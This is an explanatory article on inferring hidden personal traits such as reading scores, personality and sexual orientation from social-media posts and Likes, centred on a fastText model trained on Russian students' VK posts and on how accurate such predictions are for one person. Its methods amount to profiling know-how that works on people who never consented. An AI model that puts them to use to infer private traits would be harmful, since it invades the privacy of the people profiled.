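# Inferring personal attributes from short social-media texts with word embeddings, and whether the models transfer across platforms

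## What does it mean to infer a hidden trait from someone's posts?

Attribute inference from social-media text means estimating a fact about a person, such as their test score, age, income or personality trait, from what they posted for other purposes. Social scientists use it to study far more people than they could test or interview. Companies and governments can use the same methods on people who never agreed to take part.

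Smirnov (2019), in *Generalizable Prediction of Academic Performance from Short Texts on Social Media*, estimated Russian students' scores on the PISA reading test from their public posts on VK, Russia's counterpart to Facebook. PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, compares school systems around the world. Its scale sets the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 500, and 40 points correspond to roughly one year of schooling. A student who took the test in 2012, at about fifteen, might have about 35 short posts on VK six years later. None would give the score, and they might not mention school at all. Words associated with high scores included "Orwell", "Nabokov" and "Einstein", while star signs, car tuning, the military oath and common spelling mistakes were associated with low scores.

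The reading score in this example is an attribute, a fact about a person that the person has not stated in the text. To learn which words go with which scores, a model needs a labelled panel, a group of people whose posts are available and whose attribute has already been measured by other means. Smirnov's panel came from a long-running study of 4,400 Russian PISA participants, of whom 3,483 agreed to share their VK data and 2,468 had usable posts. The measured value, here the PISA score, is the ground truth, and the model's estimate is the prediction.

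The trait labels used as ground truth can be inaccurate. PISA was designed to describe populations, and it gives each student five "plausible values" drawn from a range rather than a single score. Smirnov (2018) pointed out in *Predicting PISA Scores from Students' Digital Traces* that these values contain random error, so a model can miss the recorded score partly because that score is inaccurate. Good labels are also expensive. Pan and Ding (2019) noted in *Social Media-based User Embedding* that many traits require a psychometric evaluation or a medical diagnosis, which few projects can afford at scale. Labelled panels therefore tend to be small.

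In this literature, prediction usually means inferring a trait from its association with how people write, not forecasting it. The students sat the test in 2012 and most of the posts came later, so the model mostly infers a past score from later writing. The association doesn't show whether reading Orwell would raise anyone's score. Text can also be used to make real forecasts. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used short essays that children had written at age 11 to estimate how far they would eventually go in education, and did about as well as their teachers' assessments.

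### Likes, and how to score a guess

The best-known early study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers rather than text. Users click Like to endorse a page, photo, band or brand. The volunteers had also supplied profile details and taken psychological tests through an application called myPersonality.

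The researchers put the data in a table with one row per person and one column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 for each Like the person had clicked and a 0 elsewhere. The table was mostly zeros and had far too many columns for an ordinary formula, so they compressed it with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that replaces the thousands of columns with a few summary columns (usually 100 in this study). Each summary column is a weighted combination of Likes that tend to attract the same people. A regression then found the weights that best turned a person's 100 numbers into an age, a personality score or a yes-or-no guess.

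For attributes that run along a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported the correlation, r, between predicted and true values. It is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for the personality trait of openness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. Squaring r gives R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, which is 56% for age but only 16% for extraversion. An R² of 16% improves the prediction for any one person only slightly. On a PISA-like scale with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 100 points, guessing the average for everybody gives a typical error of 100 points, and a model with r = 0.40 would reduce that to about 92.

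For openness, the questionnaire's own unreliability limits how accurate a prediction can appear. When the same people answered the questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so a prediction that correlates with the score at 0.43 comes close to the questionnaire's agreement with itself. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as the test score for this trait. The low correlation between the two scores also means that a 20-question form measures openness rather badly. For the other traits, the model's correlation with the score was about half the questionnaire's correlation with itself.

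For yes-or-no attributes, the study reported the area under the curve (AUC). For sexual orientation in men, this is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score for being gay than a randomly chosen straight man. Random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.88 for that comparison, 0.95 for African American and white users, 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans, and 0.60 for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21. The paper's abstract describes the first figure as correct discrimination "in 88% of cases", which is easy to misread because each case is a pair of one gay man and one straight man. The researchers counted men as gay if their profiles listed only men as their interest, which was true of 4.3% of the men in the sample. Labeling every man straight would therefore be right about 96% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5.

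All these figures measure predictions for people who were not in the model's training data. A flexible model can fit the quirks of the people it was trained on and then predict poorly for everyone else. The risk is greater with text, for which Pan and Ding counted hundreds of thousands of possible features. Kosinski and colleagues guarded against it with cross-validation. They split the volunteers into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. For the 1,350 people who took the intelligence test, that means training on 1,215 and testing on 135, ten times over. Smirnov's 2019 study left out one person at a time. In both cases, the people left out use the same site and joined the same study as the people in the training data, so a good cross-validated score does not show how well the model would do elsewhere.

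The predictive Likes often had no obvious connection to the attribute. "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users in the gay group had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular, weakly informative Likes such as "Britney Spears", and hiding the explicit pages would have protected those users very little.

### From Likes to PISA scores

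In the 2018 study, Smirnov applied the same method to school achievement, using subscriptions to VK public pages instead of Facebook Likes. The data covered the 2,637 students in the labelled Russian panel who had at least ten subscriptions, in a table with one column for each of 4,485 pages. Singular value decomposition, which did not use the test results, reduced these columns to ten components, one of which correlated with reading scores at 0.35. Pages such as World Arts and Culture, Science, and Best Poems of Great Poets were at one end of that component, and Cool Gags and Love Horoscope were at the other. Subscribers to World Arts and Culture outscored subscribers to Love Horoscope by 79 to 88 points depending on the subject, or about two years of schooling.

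Smirnov did not think the pages taught anyone anything. Most of them, including World Arts and Culture, mainly posted funny pictures and videos. Subscribing looked more like a way to present oneself as an intellectual, and World Arts and Culture's tagline ("Only intellectuals. Only hardcore") fits that reading.

In the study's main result, the model separated students below PISA proficiency Level 2, the baseline for taking part in modern society, from students at Level 5 or 6, with an AUC of 0.94 for reading, 0.92 for science and 0.90 for mathematics. These numbers are high, but the comparison leaves out most students. The model did much worse between neighbouring levels in reading, with an AUC of 0.65 for Level 2 against Level 3 and 0.58 for Level 4 against Level 5, where chance is 0.5. Smirnov wrote that the model could not reliably reconstruct raw scores. In *Personality, Gender, and Age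 in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) had already objected that a classifier tested only on high against low scorers can't be applied directly to strangers, because one would first have to know which of them belong in the middle.

### Why text travels and Likes do not

A model built on Likes or subscriptions works on only one site. The VK table, for example, has a column for Love Horoscope that Twitter data can't fill. Kosinski and colleagues expected similar predictions to be possible from browsing histories, search queries and purchases. That seems right, but only the method would carry over, and each new kind of record would need its own labelled panel. Transfer is more demanding because it means applying a model already trained on one platform or population, the source, to another, the target, without retraining it from scratch.

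People write short texts on many platforms, as tweets, Facebook posts, message-board comments and shop reviews. Smirnov built the 2019 study on that observation, which implies that an attribute people disclose on one site may become guessable on another where they did not disclose it. A model that takes words as input can run on text from any platform in the same language, but its output may not be meaningful there, since the same word can signal different things in different places. Schwartz and colleagues cite the example of "crude", which may be negative in a student essay and neutral in an energy-industry report.

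Text seems to predict traits almost as accurately as Likes. From the Facebook status updates of about 75,000 volunteers, Schwartz and colleagues predicted openness at 0.42 and extraversion at 0.38, against 0.43 and 0.40 from Likes. Both studies recruited through myPersonality, which makes them more comparable than most, although the text study kept only people who had written at least 1,000 words. Text predicted age better, at 0.84 against 0.75. Income is similarly predictable. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports correlations of up to 0.43 from the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans.

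Other studies report similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of digital traces of all kinds in which the correlations for the five main personality traits ranged from 0.29 to 0.40. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites work by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, inferred personality from Facebook posts without a labelled panel to train on. Their estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33.

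### Turning words into numbers

A regression needs numerical input, and there are three main ways to convert text into numbers.

The oldest approach relies on predefined word categories. For the most popular dictionary, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), human judges sorted common words into categories such as family, anger or cognitive processes. The program calculates the percentage of a person's words in each category. Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues, in *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis*, give the example "computational linguistic analysis is a useful psychological consideration". Two of its eight words, "analysis" and "consideration", are in the cognitive-processes category, so the sentence scores 25% for that category.

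An open-vocabulary method drops the headings and counts whatever words, short phrases and automatically detected topics the people in the sample actually use.

Word embeddings replace each word with a list of numbers, learned beforehand from unlabelled text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. According to Pan and Ding, a common way to represent a person is to average the lists for all the words that person wrote. Current ways to profile personality still include feeding a language model's embeddings into a small supervised model, as well as asking the language model directly, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

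Schwartz and colleagues compared LIWC with an open vocabulary of words, phrases and topics on the same people, training on three quarters of the volunteers and testing on the rest. The model got gender right for 78.4% of users with LIWC's 64 categories and for 91.9% with the open vocabulary. The correlation for age rose from 0.65 to 0.84 and for openness from 0.29 to 0.42. Adding LIWC to the open vocabulary brought no improvement, so the judges' categories had apparently lost information contained in the words and added none.

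This advantage depends on a large sample. Schwartz and colleagues repeated their search for words and phrases that men and women use differently on random subsets of their sample. With 50 people they found none that passed their significance test, with 500 they found 7, with 5,000 they found 1,489, and with 50,000 they found 13,152. Small samples reveal so few differences because most words are rare. Among 65,896 Facebook users, Eichstaedt and colleagues found that the 96 most frequent words made up more than half of everything written, while any given person used thousands of others rarely or never. They still recommend dictionaries for some purposes, because a dictionary category combines many rare words into one count that can be used in a small study.

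A panel of 2,468 Russian students is large enough to show that strong and weak readers use common words differently, but too small to provide much evidence about most of the vocabulary. With embeddings, a model can still weight a word that nobody in the panel used, based on similarly used words that do appear in their posts.

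## How do a small panel and a large body of unlabelled text make a predictor?

Smirnov built the VK model in two stages. The first turned words into numbers, using about 1.9 billion words of public VK posts with no test scores attached. The second, a linear regression, needed test scores, but the small labelled panel was enough. *Estimating educational outcomes from students’ short texts on social media* (Smirnov, 2020), the journal version of the 2019 paper, describes both stages.

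### Who is in the panel

The students came from Trajectories in Education and Careers, a study covering 42 Russian regions. In 2018, Smirnov collected the public VK posts of the 3,483 students who had consented, but 498 of them had no public posts. Smirnov then removed reposts, posts without text, and posts with links, because a link can mean that a program wrote the post. That left 130,575 posts by 2,468 students, or about 53 each on average.

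The study began with a representative sample of 4,400 Russian ninth-graders. Smirnov warns that the remaining 2,468 (56%) may no longer be representative. They exclude students who did not use VK, refused consent, kept everything private or only reposted other people's jokes.

### How fastText gives a word its numbers

Smirnov used fastText, a free program from Facebook's AI research lab, for the embeddings. Any unbroken run of Cyrillic or Latin letters and hyphens counted as a word. One placeholder replaced all numbers, and another replaced all web addresses. The vocabulary was large, at 2.5 million words, partly because every inflected form, slang spelling and frequent typo counted separately.

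The training task needs no labels because the text itself supplies the right answers. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that goes through the text one word at a time and tries to tell each word's real neighbours, up to five on each side, from words drawn at random.

Every word has a vector of 300 numbers for when it is the middle word, and a second list of 300 for when it is a neighbour. To score a pair, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products to get s. The loss for a real neighbour is log(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.05 when s = 3 and 3.05 when s = −3. For a random word the loss is log(1 + e^s), so the two values swap. Bojanowski and colleagues drew five random words for each real neighbour. After each comparison, the program changes all the numbers involved slightly to lower the loss.

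Words used in similar ways therefore end up with similar lists of numbers. "Orwell" and "Huxley" both occur near words such as "novel", so both must have a high s with those words, and similar lists will produce that.

Older programs kept a separate list of numbers for each word and ignored its spelling. fastText adds together the lists for a word's pieces, which are three to six characters long, and a list for the whole word. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a 2021 textbook, gives the example of "where", whose three-character pieces are "<wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re>". The symbols "<" and ">" mark the start and end of a word, so the piece "her" inside "where" stays separate from the word "her".

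Splitting words into pieces helps in Russian, which has six grammatical cases. "Kniga" (book) becomes "knigu" when it is the object of a verb. Each form has fourteen pieces, and they share six, so training on one form also improves the vector for the other. Bojanowski and colleagues measured the rank correlation between vector similarity and human judgements of similarity. For Russian it was 0.59 and 0.60 with whole-word methods and 0.66 with pieces. On a test of common English words, pieces brought no gain (0.71, against 0.72 and 0.73).

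Typos benefit in the same way. "Definately" shares 16 of its 34 pieces with "definitely", so a misspelling that is absent from the corpus still gets a vector related to the right one. The whole word is also a piece, and if a misspelling is common enough to enter the vocabulary, that piece gets its own vector, learned from the posts in which it appears. The regression can therefore detect common misspellings more easily than it could from the smaller pieces alone.

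### From words to a post, and from posts to a person

Smirnov turned each post into 300 numbers by averaging the vectors of its words, then paired these numbers with the PISA reading score of the student who wrote the post. The regression found the constant, b, and 300 weights, w, that minimized the total squared difference between predicted and recorded scores. To score a student, Smirnov averaged the predictions for that student's posts.

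Most posts contain very little information about how well the person who wrote them reads. "Happy birthday!" is labelled 400 if a weak reader wrote it and 600 if a strong reader did, so the best prediction is near the average. The fitted weights therefore move the prediction for any one post only slightly from the average, and accuracy for a person depends heavily on how many of their posts are available.

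Averaging followed by a linear regression has an exact property that makes the model easy to inspect. Take a post of n words with vectors v₁ to vₙ. Its predicted score is

score(post) = b + w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where w · v means multiplying each weight by the matching number in v and adding up. A weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums, and the average of n copies of b is b, so this is the same as

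score(post) = [(b + w · v₁) + (b + w · v₂) + … + (b + w · vₙ)] / n

Each term in round brackets is the score the model would give to a post consisting of that one word, so a post's score is the average of its words' scores.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the constant was 480 and the weights were 40 and −20. Three invented words would get these scores:

| Word | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
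| novel | (0.9, 0.1) | 480 + 36 − 2 = 514 |
| horoscope | (0.1, 0.9) | 480 + 4 − 18 = 466 |
| today | (0.5, 0.2) | 480 + 20 − 4 = 496 |

A post made up of these three words has the average vector (0.5, 0.4) and a score of 480 + 20 − 8 = 492. The average of 514, 466 and 496 is also 492.

Word order therefore has no effect. "I never read books" gets the average of its four word scores, and "read" and "book" are both high-scoring words in Smirnov's model. Every post also counts equally in a person's score, whatever its length. If a student has written a one-word post that scores 514 and a ten-word post that scores 480, the student's score is 497. Averaging over all eleven words would give about 483.

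Averaging post by post may still be the better choice. Pan and Ding cite work on topic models, which describe a text by its mix of themes. In that work, finding the topics of each post and then averaging them often described users better than combining all their posts into one document, perhaps because a short post tends to have a single topic.

Training also treats each post as a separate row, so a student with 300 posts has about a hundred times as much influence on the weights as a student with three. If frequent posters write differently from other students, the weights will suit them best. The 130,575 rows contain the scores of only 2,468 people, so the data are less rich than they look.

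The alternative is to average each student's post vectors first and fit the regression on one row per student. Applying the model would work as before, because the average of a student's post scores equals the score of that student's average vector. Only the fitted weights would differ. There would be about eight students for each of the 300 weights, and an ordinary regression would overfit. Researchers usually address this with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Smirnov's post-level regression has a similar safeguard, because posts by the same student differ but share a label, which keeps the weights small.

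Because the model trains on individual posts, testing it on randomly held-out posts could overstate its accuracy. It would have trained on other posts by the same students and could do well by picking up their personal habits. Smirnov avoids this by leaving out one student at a time.

### Scoring a word that nobody in the panel used

Only the constant and the 300 weights have to be estimated from the panel. With these and the word vectors, the model can score every word in the VK vocabulary, including words that no student in the panel wrote.

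Smirnov's example is "Newt", a name from the Harry Potter universe. Suppose it never occurs in the panel's posts, but strong readers use other Harry Potter words more often than weak readers do. The fitted regression will then give high scores to vectors like those of the other Harry Potter words. "Newt" appears in similar contexts in the 1.9 billion words of VK text, so its vector is close to theirs and its score is also high. In the two-number example, a new word with the vector (0.8, 0.1) would score 510, just below "novel".

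A model based on word counts can't score a word that nobody in the panel used, because it needs a separate weight for every word and can estimate that weight only from people who used it. With word embeddings, Smirnov scored all 2.5 million words in the vocabulary and published the list.

In the 2019 version, Smirnov described the scores of words absent from the panel as reliable only if the words are frequent enough in the text that produced the vectors. If a word is missing from that text as well, fastText can still build a vector from the word's pieces, but the score then depends only on spelling, so a surname that resembles a common word would get part of that word's score.

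The model also gives nearly the same score to two words with nearly the same vector, even if strong and weak readers use them very differently. The regression learns about regions of the vocabulary, so a word that is used differently from its neighbours gets the wrong score.

### Which text the vectors should come from

Smirnov first tested simpler features. Students who used more emoji, exclamation marks and capitalised words had slightly lower reading scores. Scores were higher among students who wrote longer posts, used longer words or more Latin letters, or had a larger vocabulary. The best single feature was the entropy of a student's text, a measure of how varied and hard to predict it is, which had a correlation of 0.20 with reading scores.

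The baseline model used TF-IDF, a standard way of counting words that gives less weight to terms that turn up in many posts. It covered the 1,000 most common words and word pairs, excluding function words such as "and" or "in". Smirnov compared it with fastText vectors from three sources, one of which was Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.

| How the model represents a post | Correlation with reading score (r) | Share of variation explained (R²) |
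|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.284 | 8% |
| fastText vectors from Wikipedia | 0.335 | 11% |
| fastText vectors from Common Crawl | 0.359 | 13% |
| fastText vectors from VK | 0.420 | 18% |

With 2,468 students, sampling error could shift any of these correlations by about 0.02. The VK vectors' lead is much larger than that, but the difference between Wikipedia and Common Crawl is less certain.

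The gap between word counts and embeddings probably overstates what embeddings contribute, because the word-count baseline was weak. It used only a thousand terms, while Schwartz and colleagues had used far more words, phrases and topics on their Facebook sample. It also left out function words, which the averaged vectors included, and this may have weakened it further. In *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025), even the weakest word-count model beat the best embedding model at telling James Madison's writing from Alexander Hamilton's in the Federalist Papers, American political essays of the 1780s. The study attributes this to function words and small habits of style, which embeddings tend to blur.

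The comparison among the three sets of vectors is cleaner, because the students, their posts and the regression were the same each time. Smirnov doesn't say which ready-made vectors the study used, but the likely candidates are two public fastText collections described in *Multi-SimLex* (2020), one made from Wikipedia alone and one from Common Crawl plus Wikipedia. Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, count 824 million Russian words in Wikipedia and 102.8 billion in Common Crawl. If Smirnov used these collections, the VK vectors did better with about one fiftieth of the text used for the Common Crawl vectors, so the amount of text can't explain the result.

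Vocabulary is probably part of the reason. Slang, abbreviations, misspellings and the names of games are common on VK and rare in an encyclopedia. Web text is closer to VK posts, but Grave and colleagues kept only lines longer than 100 characters when they prepared Common Crawl, which would have removed a lot of chat and short comments. In Smirnov's sample, 85% of VK posts were shorter than 140 characters.

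The same word can also appear near different words in different sources. "Sagittarius" is likely to appear near other constellations in an encyclopedia and near love advice on VK. Vectors trained on VK may also capture something about the writers, since words favoured by the same kind of people tend to occur together. Smirnov did not test these explanations separately. Bojanowski and colleagues had already recommended retraining word vectors on text relevant to the application.

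Anyone who wants to predict the same trait on another platform can easily follow that advice, because training vectors requires text but no test scores. It may not require much text. Bojanowski and colleagues found that fastText vectors trained on 5% of the German Wikipedia matched human judgements better than vectors from an older method trained on all of it.

The regression's 300 weights work only with the vectors they were fitted to, because the individual numbers in a vector have no fixed meaning and a second training run would arrange them differently. To use new vectors, a researcher would have to convert the panel's VK posts with them and fit the regression again. This requires no new students, but vectors made for another platform may suit the panel's posts less well. Smirnov kept both the vectors and the weights unchanged when moving from VK posts to tweets.

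### The high-scoring and low-scoring words

Because every word has a score, the scores show which words influence the model's predictions. Among words that occurred at least five times in the training data, Smirnov took the 400 with the highest and lowest scores and plotted them with t-SNE, a technique that draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, with similar lists close together.

Several groups stood out among the high-scoring words:

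- literature, with Bradbury, Huxley, Faulkner, Brodsky, Camus and Shakespeare, and also "Dandelion" and "Fahrenheit", which presumably come from Bradbury's titles
- reading itself ("read", "reread", "book", "volume", "published")
- physics ("universe", "quantum", "theory", "string", "hole", "Newton", "Hawking")
- English words such as "above", "saying", "yours" and "must"
- various synonyms for thinking and remembering

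Besides star signs, army terms and spelling mistakes, the low-scoring words included names of popular computer games and words about cars and road accidents, such as "wheels", "traffic collision" and the name of the traffic police.

Smirnov also ranked selected words from areas such as literature, politics and food, and took the plausible order as confirmation of the model's "face validity". This is weak support, because people can think of a reason for almost any ranking after seeing it. The correlation of 0.420 for students left out of training is better evidence. The rankings also don't show whether these words reflect reading skill or the social group of the people who use them.

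A weakness of static vectors is that they give each word the same numbers wherever it occurs. "String" scores high because of string theory, and the word counts just as much in a post about a broken guitar string.

### Contextual encoders on small panels

Contextual encoders address this problem by giving each word numbers that depend on the words around it, so "string" gets different numbers near "guitar" than near "quantum". A widely used one is RoBERTa, which Facebook researchers released in 2019. They trained it by hiding words in a large body of text and having the model fill them in.

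As in Smirnov's basic design, unlabelled text supplies the representation and a small panel supplies the labels. Ganesan, Matero and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP*, worked out how to do this with only a few hundred people. They averaged RoBERTa's word vectors over each message and then over each person's messages, which gave 768 numbers per person. With 500 people, a regression on those numbers has more weights to estimate than there are people.

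Ganesan and colleagues therefore compressed the 768 numbers first, most successfully with principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of the method that Kosinski and colleagues applied to Likes. PCA finds the combinations of numbers along which people differ most and keeps only those. It needs no labels, so they could run it on text from 56,000 Facebook users whose traits they did not use. They then used ridge regression to predict traits from the compressed numbers.

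Compression to 128 numbers helped most when the panel was very small. With 100 people, the correlation for openness rose from 0.213 to 0.248 and for extraversion from 0.167 to 0.189. With 500 people, openness hardly changed (0.382 and 0.384), extraversion went from 0.331 to 0.346, and age got slightly worse, from 0.737 to 0.729. (The personality figures include a correction for the unreliability of the questionnaire, which makes them higher than uncorrected ones.)

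The number of dimensions needed also depended on the trait. Ganesan and colleagues looked for the smallest number that performed as well as the best setting, within statistical error. With 2,000 people, close to the size of Smirnov's panel, that number was 64 for mental health, 90 for personality, and all 768 for age and gender. They did not test predictions of reading scores.

An encoder can also be fine-tuned, which means training the model itself further on the labelled examples. This did worse on small panels. With 500 people, predictions of age correlated with true age at 0.64 after fine-tuning and at 0.66 with RoBERTa left unchanged. The gap was much larger for gender, where F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.60 after fine-tuning and 0.74 with the unchanged model. Ganesan and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two layers, but those contain tens of millions of parameters.

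RoBERTa also did better than BERT, an earlier encoder of similar size, on most of their tasks. They suggested that RoBERTa's training text contained more everyday human writing, which fits Smirnov's finding that vectors trained on text from VK did better than vectors trained on Wikipedia.

The evidence that contextual encoders beat simpler methods on panels like these is mixed. *Menta* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which these encoders clearly outperformed both word counts and static vectors at detecting mental health conditions from Reddit posts. But in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023) used the compressed RoBERTa recipe to predict depression, stress and life satisfaction, with about the same accuracy as older models that counted words and topics.

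Newer studies have mostly compared contextual models with each other. In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) tested which of a model's internal vectors best represents a person. Using panels of 120 and 180 people, they predicted how pleasant and energetic people felt, and their empathy and distress after reading news stories. Averaging the vectors of all words generally worked best. With GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the person-level correlation averaged 0.53 with this method and 0.32 with the last word's vector alone.

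They also tested a model that keeps a running summary of everything an author has written. The summary reached only 0.38, while the average of the model's word vectors reached 0.60, the best result in the study. So averaging word vectors, as Smirnov did, still works well even with models built for something more sophisticated.

Marker, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Document-Tuned Transformer Representations for Person-level Mental Health Assessment*, compared RoBERTa-large with a copy trained further on more than a billion sentence pairs so that whole texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They averaged each person's message vectors and fitted a ridge regression for each of many psychological measures. The average correlation was 0.561 for the original and 0.572 for the copy in a panel of 1,307 people, and 0.416 and 0.472 in a panel of 120.

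The gain was larger in the panel with more text per person, about 85 messages compared with 6. Correlations this high are probably due partly to the type of text. People in the larger panel were answering the question "How is your mental health?", and their answers are a much more direct source than a student's public posts.

Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, tested a commercial text embedding from OpenAI on 1,568 Reddit users who had reported personality scores. It did only slightly better than BERT and RoBERTa. It took about 48 hours and $20 to compute, while BERT and RoBERTa took two hours and cost nothing.

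Their absolute accuracy is hard to interpret because they treated all 935,102 posts as independent samples and don't mention keeping each person's posts together when they split the data. With about 600 posts per person, most people were probably in both the training and test sets, a problem Smirnov avoided.

None of these last three studies included static vectors, so they don't show how much a predictor trained on a panel of 2,500 people would improve if a newer model replaced fastText. The replacement would also make the predictor harder to interpret. If a post's vector is the average of its words' contextual vectors and the regression is linear, the post's score is still the average of its words' scores. But a word's score now varies with the sentence, so no single list can cover the whole vocabulary. Even closely related models can give the same word very different scores. When Marker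 and colleagues placed single words on a scale from few to many depressive symptoms, "alright" fell near the high end with the retrained copy of RoBERTa and near the low end with the original.

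## How accurate is the prediction for one person?

The predictions of Smirnov's model correlate with reading scores at 0.42, but the study's best-known figure is 94%. *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Predict Students’ Educational Outcomes*, an article from Smirnov's own institute, HSE University, reports that the model predicts the academic success of Russian high-school students with 94% accuracy. Most readers would take this to mean that it is right about 94 students in 100.

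In the journal version of the study, Smirnov compared students below PISA Level 2 with students at Levels 5 and 6 and reported an AUC of 0.937. This means that, given one random student from each group, the model ranks the two correctly about 94% of the time. The comparison excludes students at Levels 2, 3 and 4, so the figure doesn't show how well the model ranks them. Smirnov's 2019 preprint included neither the 94% figure nor this comparison.

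The journal version gives the AUC for every pair of levels, rounded here to two decimals:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Level 1 | | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Level 2 | | | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Level 3 | | | | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Level 4 | | | | | 0.67 | 0.77 |
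| Level 5 | | | | | | 0.57 |

The AUC is between 0.57 and 0.67 for neighbouring levels and rises to 0.987 for the two ends of the scale. It exceeds 0.9 only when the students being compared are at least four levels apart. The overall AUC of 0.937 is close to the value for Level 1 against Level 5, presumably because most of the weakest students are at Level 1 and most of the strongest at Level 5.

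These groups are very far apart. In 2012, Level 2 started just above 407 points and Level 5 just above 625, according to NCES, the statistics agency of the US Department of Education. Even the weakest student in the top group was therefore 218 points ahead of the best student in the bottom group, which is more than five years of schooling. A teacher could probably tell such students apart from a few pages of their writing.

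Most students belong to neither group. In Russia, 22.3% of fifteen-year-olds scored below Level 2 in reading in 2012 and 4.6% reached Level 5 or above, according to NCES, so about 73% were in between. If someone picked two Russian students at random, the chance of getting one from each extreme group would be about 2%. For two students picked at random from all levels, a correlation of 0.42 means that the model puts them in the right order about 64 times in 100. (This assumes that scores and predictions follow normal, bell-shaped curves, as do the other conversions below.)

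### How much more posts help

To measure how much extra posts help, Smirnov took the students with at least 20 posts and predicted each one's score from one post, then from two, and so on up to 20. The correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.237 with one post to 0.541 with 20, raising the share of variation explained from 6% to 29%. The same students appeared at every step, so the improvement came from the extra posts.

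The reason is that a post's score has two parts. One is the student's usual level, which is similar from post to post. The other depends on what the post happens to be about, such as a birthday, a football match or a novel. Averaging many posts cancels most of the second part and leaves the first. Psychologists have long used a formula for the same situation in testing, where each extra question makes a test more reliable. Applied to posts, it is

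r(n) = ρ × √( nλ / (1 + (n − 1)λ) )

Here n is the number of posts and r(n) is the correlation with the true score. λ (lambda) is the share of the variation in post scores that comes from lasting differences between students. ρ (rho) is the correlation the model would reach with an unlimited number of posts.

Smirnov did not fit this formula, so the values below are a new estimate based only on the two published correlations. With one post, the formula reduces to ρ√λ, which must equal 0.237. Dividing the correlation for 20 posts by the correlation for one post and squaring the result gives 20 / (1 + 19λ) = 5.21, so λ ≈ 0.15 and ρ ≈ 0.61.

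| Posts per student | Correlation (r) | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 0.24 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 24% |
| 20 (measured) | 0.54 | 29% |
| 50 | 0.58 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 36% |
| No limit | 0.61 | 38% |

The first few posts improve the prediction most. Going from one post to five adds 0.18 to the correlation, while going from 20 to 100 adds less than 0.06. By this estimate, even a complete archive of a student's posts would leave more than 60% of the variation in reading scores unexplained.

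The ceiling is uncertain. Two measurements always fit a formula with two unknowns exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the formula is right. Small errors in the measurements also shift the ceiling. If the correlation for 20 posts were really 0.50, the ceiling would be 0.55, and if it were 0.58, the ceiling would be 0.68. The formula also treats all posts as interchangeable, but ten posts from exam week probably contain less information than ten posts from ten different months. Finally, the ceiling applies only to this model and test. A model that extracted more information from each post could have a higher ceiling, although random error in the PISA scores would still limit it.

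The correlation for the whole panel was 0.42, but the students had 53 posts each on average, for which the formula gives about 0.58. It gives 0.42 for only five posts. This must be partly because a few heavy posters raise the average number of posts, while students with only a handful lower the correlation. Students who post a lot may also be easier to predict, in which case the curve would be too high for everyone else.

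With the Russian shares of weak and strong readers, a correlation of 0.42 should produce an AUC of about 0.87 between the two extreme groups, and a correlation of 0.54 should produce about 0.93. The published AUC of 0.937 (the 94% figure) therefore looks like a result for students with plenty of posts. Smirnov doesn't say which students the comparison covers. If it covers the whole panel, the model separates the extremes better than its overall correlation suggests.

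The abstract of the journal version also wrongly describes the 94% as accuracy in distinguishing *posts* by strong and weak students. The analysis compares people, each scored on the average of their posts. For a single post, a correlation of 0.237 implies an AUC of about 0.72, even between the weakest and the strongest readers.

Averaging repeated estimates for one person reduces the errors that vary between estimates, but not the consistent ones. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, asked two commercial language models to rate the personality of 1,214 Italian Facebook users, ten times per user for each year of posts. The average of ten ratings had a reliability of at least 0.947, where 1 is perfect, but even the combined ratings correlated with users' own questionnaire scores at no more than 0.31.

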